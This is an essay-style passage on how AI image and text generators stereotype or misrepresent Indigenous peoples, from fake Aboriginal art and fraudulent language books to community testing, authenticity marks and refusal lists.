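The most detailed evidence comes from Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*. They used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, to make pictures of people from 16 countries at home, at work, cooking, hiking, shopping for groceries and playing sports. They generated 25 images for each prompt.

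The team then measured how much the pictures changed with the activity. A program called CLIP turned each picture into a list of numbers, and the team compared the lists for, say, "person from Egypt cooking" and plain "person from Egypt":

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two lists. A score near 1 means the pictures look almost the same, whatever the person is doing. The scores averaged 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, and 0.74 for the other 13 countries. Papua New Guinea, where most people are Indigenous, had the highest score, 0.88. The pictures showed its people shirtless and in face paint even at work or on a flight.

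Adding the word "Indigenous" to prompts about Americans and Australians similarly produced people in traditional headgear and ornaments, whatever the activity. When the team asked for people in caps, the images showed Americans in caps but Indigenous Americans still in feathered headgear. A user who notices the stereotype may therefore be unable to correct it by changing the prompt. This part of the study rests on the researchers' own reading of the images, which they call subjective, and they worked mainly with one generator.

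Tama Leaver and Suzanne Srdarov found similar clichés in images from five commercial AI tools. *Generative Imaginaries of Australia* analyses about 700 of these images, which are full of red dirt, Uluṟu and "typical" Indigenous Australians. The Australian families the tools generated were overwhelmingly white, the researchers wrote in Startup Daily. Indigenous people were mostly missing from images of Australians in general, and were caricatured when the tools depicted them specifically.

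Old photographs may contribute to this. For *'We can see a savage'* (2025), Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues collected 3,800 captions that the image tool Midjourney produced for photographs of "human zoos", exhibitions where Europeans and Americans displayed colonised people. They call the results disturbing and treat them as an example of the colonial gaze. Outsiders took such pictures and own the archives, so the descendants of the people shown could not have kept the pictures out of a training corpus.

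AI-written stories have the same problem, at least in India. For *TALES* (2025), 108 annotators from 71 Indian regions checked stories that six language models wrote in English and 13 Indian languages. Misrepresentation was common, and worse in the Indian languages and for less-known regions. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawai'i, a participant complained that generative AI tells Hawaiian history from the US government's perspective.

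### AI pictures for sale

Guenzler (2025) reported in *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks* that Adobe Stock, which sells images for advertising and publishing, carried AI-made pictures of "Indigenous Australians" with random body markings. According to Arts Law's *The problem with AI generated images*, each Aboriginal language group has its own markings and strict rules for using them. Random markings therefore make a picture inaccurate and, like a forged signature, falsely suggest a group's identity and approval.

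ChannelNews found that a search for "aboriginal art" on Adobe Stock returned 358,852 results. That total includes work by people, so it isn't a count of fakes. But one contributor offered roughly 8,000 works, which would take a painter about 22 years at one picture a day.

Some fakes imitate specific traditions. Crikey found a Shutterstock image whose prompt named both Wandjina and Gwion Gwion figures, which belong to another Kimberley rock art tradition. On Facebook, history-themed pages passed off an AI-generated six-metre figure as ancient Wandjina art. AAP FactCheck's *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'* cited experts and a local Indigenous artist who said it looked like nothing in the region.

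### Language books with false words

Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, ordered a book of common Ojibwe verbs from Amazon and found that AI had written it. Academica's *How AI impacts Indigenous language learning resources, intellectual property* says the book was "riddled with inaccurate translations" and that similar books exploit Plains Cree, Inuktitut and Yurok. In Anishinabek News' *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, McLeod-Shabogesic says the sellers invent an author who claims to be a lifelong teacher, and change the name and community to suit the language. She worries most about new learners, who can't tell that the words are wrong and may give up when they find out.

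Producing such a book takes very little work. In ALTLab's *AI* (2024), a researcher at the University of Alberta's language lab describes asking ChatGPT for the ten most common Cree verbs, with definitions, example sentences and an index. He feared that a seller could ask for 1,000 verbs instead, and do the same for any language.

A study of Irish, a minority language with far more written material than Cree, shows why learners are easy to fool. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) counted the words that two OpenAI models made up while translating into Irish. GPT-4 made up 21 and a smaller model 52, but 71 percent of GPT-4's words followed the rules of Irish word formation, against 40 percent of the smaller model's. Each word GPT-4 made up was therefore more likely to look like real Irish. The study adds that a well-formed new word can be useful where Irish has no official term.

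Models can invent text when they translate languages with less data. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), models translating medical conversations from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, often produced text unrelated to the original, some of it racist or violent. Newer models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, though the improvement may come last for small languages.

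### Marks and labels

An authenticity mark identifies genuine work. Australia introduced one in 1999, a boomerang-shaped tick. An Indigenous arts association ran the scheme and checked each artist's identity. Artists paid A$30 to apply, A$20 a year to renew and nine cents a label. Only about 160 used it. Reportedly three-quarters of applicants failed the identity requirements, and art centres already had their own ways of showing authenticity. The scheme closed in 2003.

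A mark might help a gallery's customers choose a real painting over a generated one. It does nothing about the output of a general-purpose model, because someone who generates a picture for a school poster never compares it with marked work.

Mandatory disclosure puts the burden of labelling on imitators. The consumer regulator would check compliance, with tips from buyers and competitors. The Commission's version would cover digital designs offered for sale in Australia, including those on stock sites, which are few enough to inspect. But the pictures Crikey found were already labelled as AI-made, and they were still on sale. A notice that no Indigenous person had authorised the picture would tell buyers more, but it would probably be lost once a customer put the picture on a brochure. The rule would not cover pictures that people generate for themselves, because those are never offered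 for sale.

Amazon's response to the language books suggests how weak enforcement can be. According to APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, Amazon took the book down after APTN contacted it. Amazon said its content guidelines apply to all books, "whether AI-generated or not", but enforcing them still requires someone who reads Cree to notice the problem.

### Community testing

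Members of a community can test a model before or after its release without supplying examples of their own culture. The evaluation sheet in *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image models, has evaluators write what they expect of a picture, then record which expectations it met and whether it contains stereotypes.

Testing works well on common faults. If a generator puts feathers on nine Indigenous people out of ten, a small panel will see it within minutes. Rare faults are much harder to find. If testers look at $n$ pictures and find nothing offensive, the true failure rate could, at 95 percent confidence, still be as high as

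$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test panel finds nothing offensive in 300 pictures, the rate of offensive pictures could still be 1 percent. At that rate, a million such pictures requested by users could include 10,000 offensive ones. The Media Office at Uluṟu looks at individual pictures before publication, whereas a test panel sees only a sample.

Software can partly close that gap. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), from researchers at Microsoft, Canva and two American universities, describes training a model to predict how a particular community would rate a picture. In tests with three disability communities, these models matched the communities' ratings much better than standard measures did. The researchers also used the models to filter pictures, so a community could rate a sample and a model could then check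 every output.

This may not work equally well for Indigenous peoples. A scorer for one Aboriginal language group would give wrong scores for its neighbours' body markings, so each people would need its own. The researchers also published their rating data. Under CARE, the people concerned would make that decision.

The larger weakness is that the developer decides what to do with the results. Te Hiku Media's language specialists could hold back a faulty model because they worked for its owner. An outside panel can do so only if a contract gives it that power.

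### Refusal by the model

Refusing a prompt is closer to what the Media Office does, because it can stop an image before anyone sees it. Leaver and Srdarov found that some tools refused prompts, and did so more often when the prompts contained "child" or "children". Companies that already block sensitive categories can also block Wandjina figures for users who can't show permission.

The provider would do the checking, using a list the owners wrote. Such a list could reveal secrets, but the park's rules avoid this by naming the north-east face of Uluṟu as off limits without telling the stories that belong there. A similar list for AI could name publicly known figures and places and leave out anything whose existence is secret.

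A tool that rejected every prompt containing "Aboriginal" would leave only the white families Leaver and Srdarov found, and would turn away Aboriginal teachers and artists. A narrow list avoids most of this. However, refusal works only while the provider runs the model. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open model can remove the filter, and users of a strict service can move to a looser one. A filter would still be worth having on the services that millions of people use, since most people who generate a picture for a poster won't look for a way around it.

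### Does better portrayal need more data?

A developer can respond to these complaints by saying that the model needs better examples and asking the community for them. This is largely true for languages, since a model can't produce correct Cree verbs unless it has learned them somewhere. A single correction from a teacher gives the company little, but a thousand corrections give it a substantial set of teaching material.

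The reply is much weaker for portrayal. When *TALES* turned the errors its annotators had marked into quiz questions, the models answered them with surprisingly high accuracy. They apparently had much of the knowledge but failed to use it in stories. Stable Diffusion could draw caps, and did so for other Americans. Training it on ceremonies, songs or clan designs would not have taught it that an Indigenous American can wear one. Ratings, instructions and ordinary photographs that people are happy to share seem more likely to help.

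A community can also test a language model without handing over a corpus. It could keep its test sentences private, as Te Hiku does with its benchmark, run the model on them and publish only the score. If a company hosts the model, the sentences still pass through its computers, so the community would need a promise that the company won't train on them. A model that fails could refer learners to the community's own dictionary or classes instead of writing in the language. That would suit a people that doesn't want companies teaching its language at all.

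Developers should pay communities for testing because it is work. Some communities may reasonably refuse to take part even if paid, because their corrections would improve a product built on material taken without consent.

Correcting inaccurate AI images also does nothing to reduce competition for work. Koyah Morgan-Banke, a model and formline artist from the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations in British Columbia, says in *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models* (O'Malley, 2026) that she competes with computer-generated models for jobs. If image generators portrayed Indigenous women accurately, she would probably lose more work to them.
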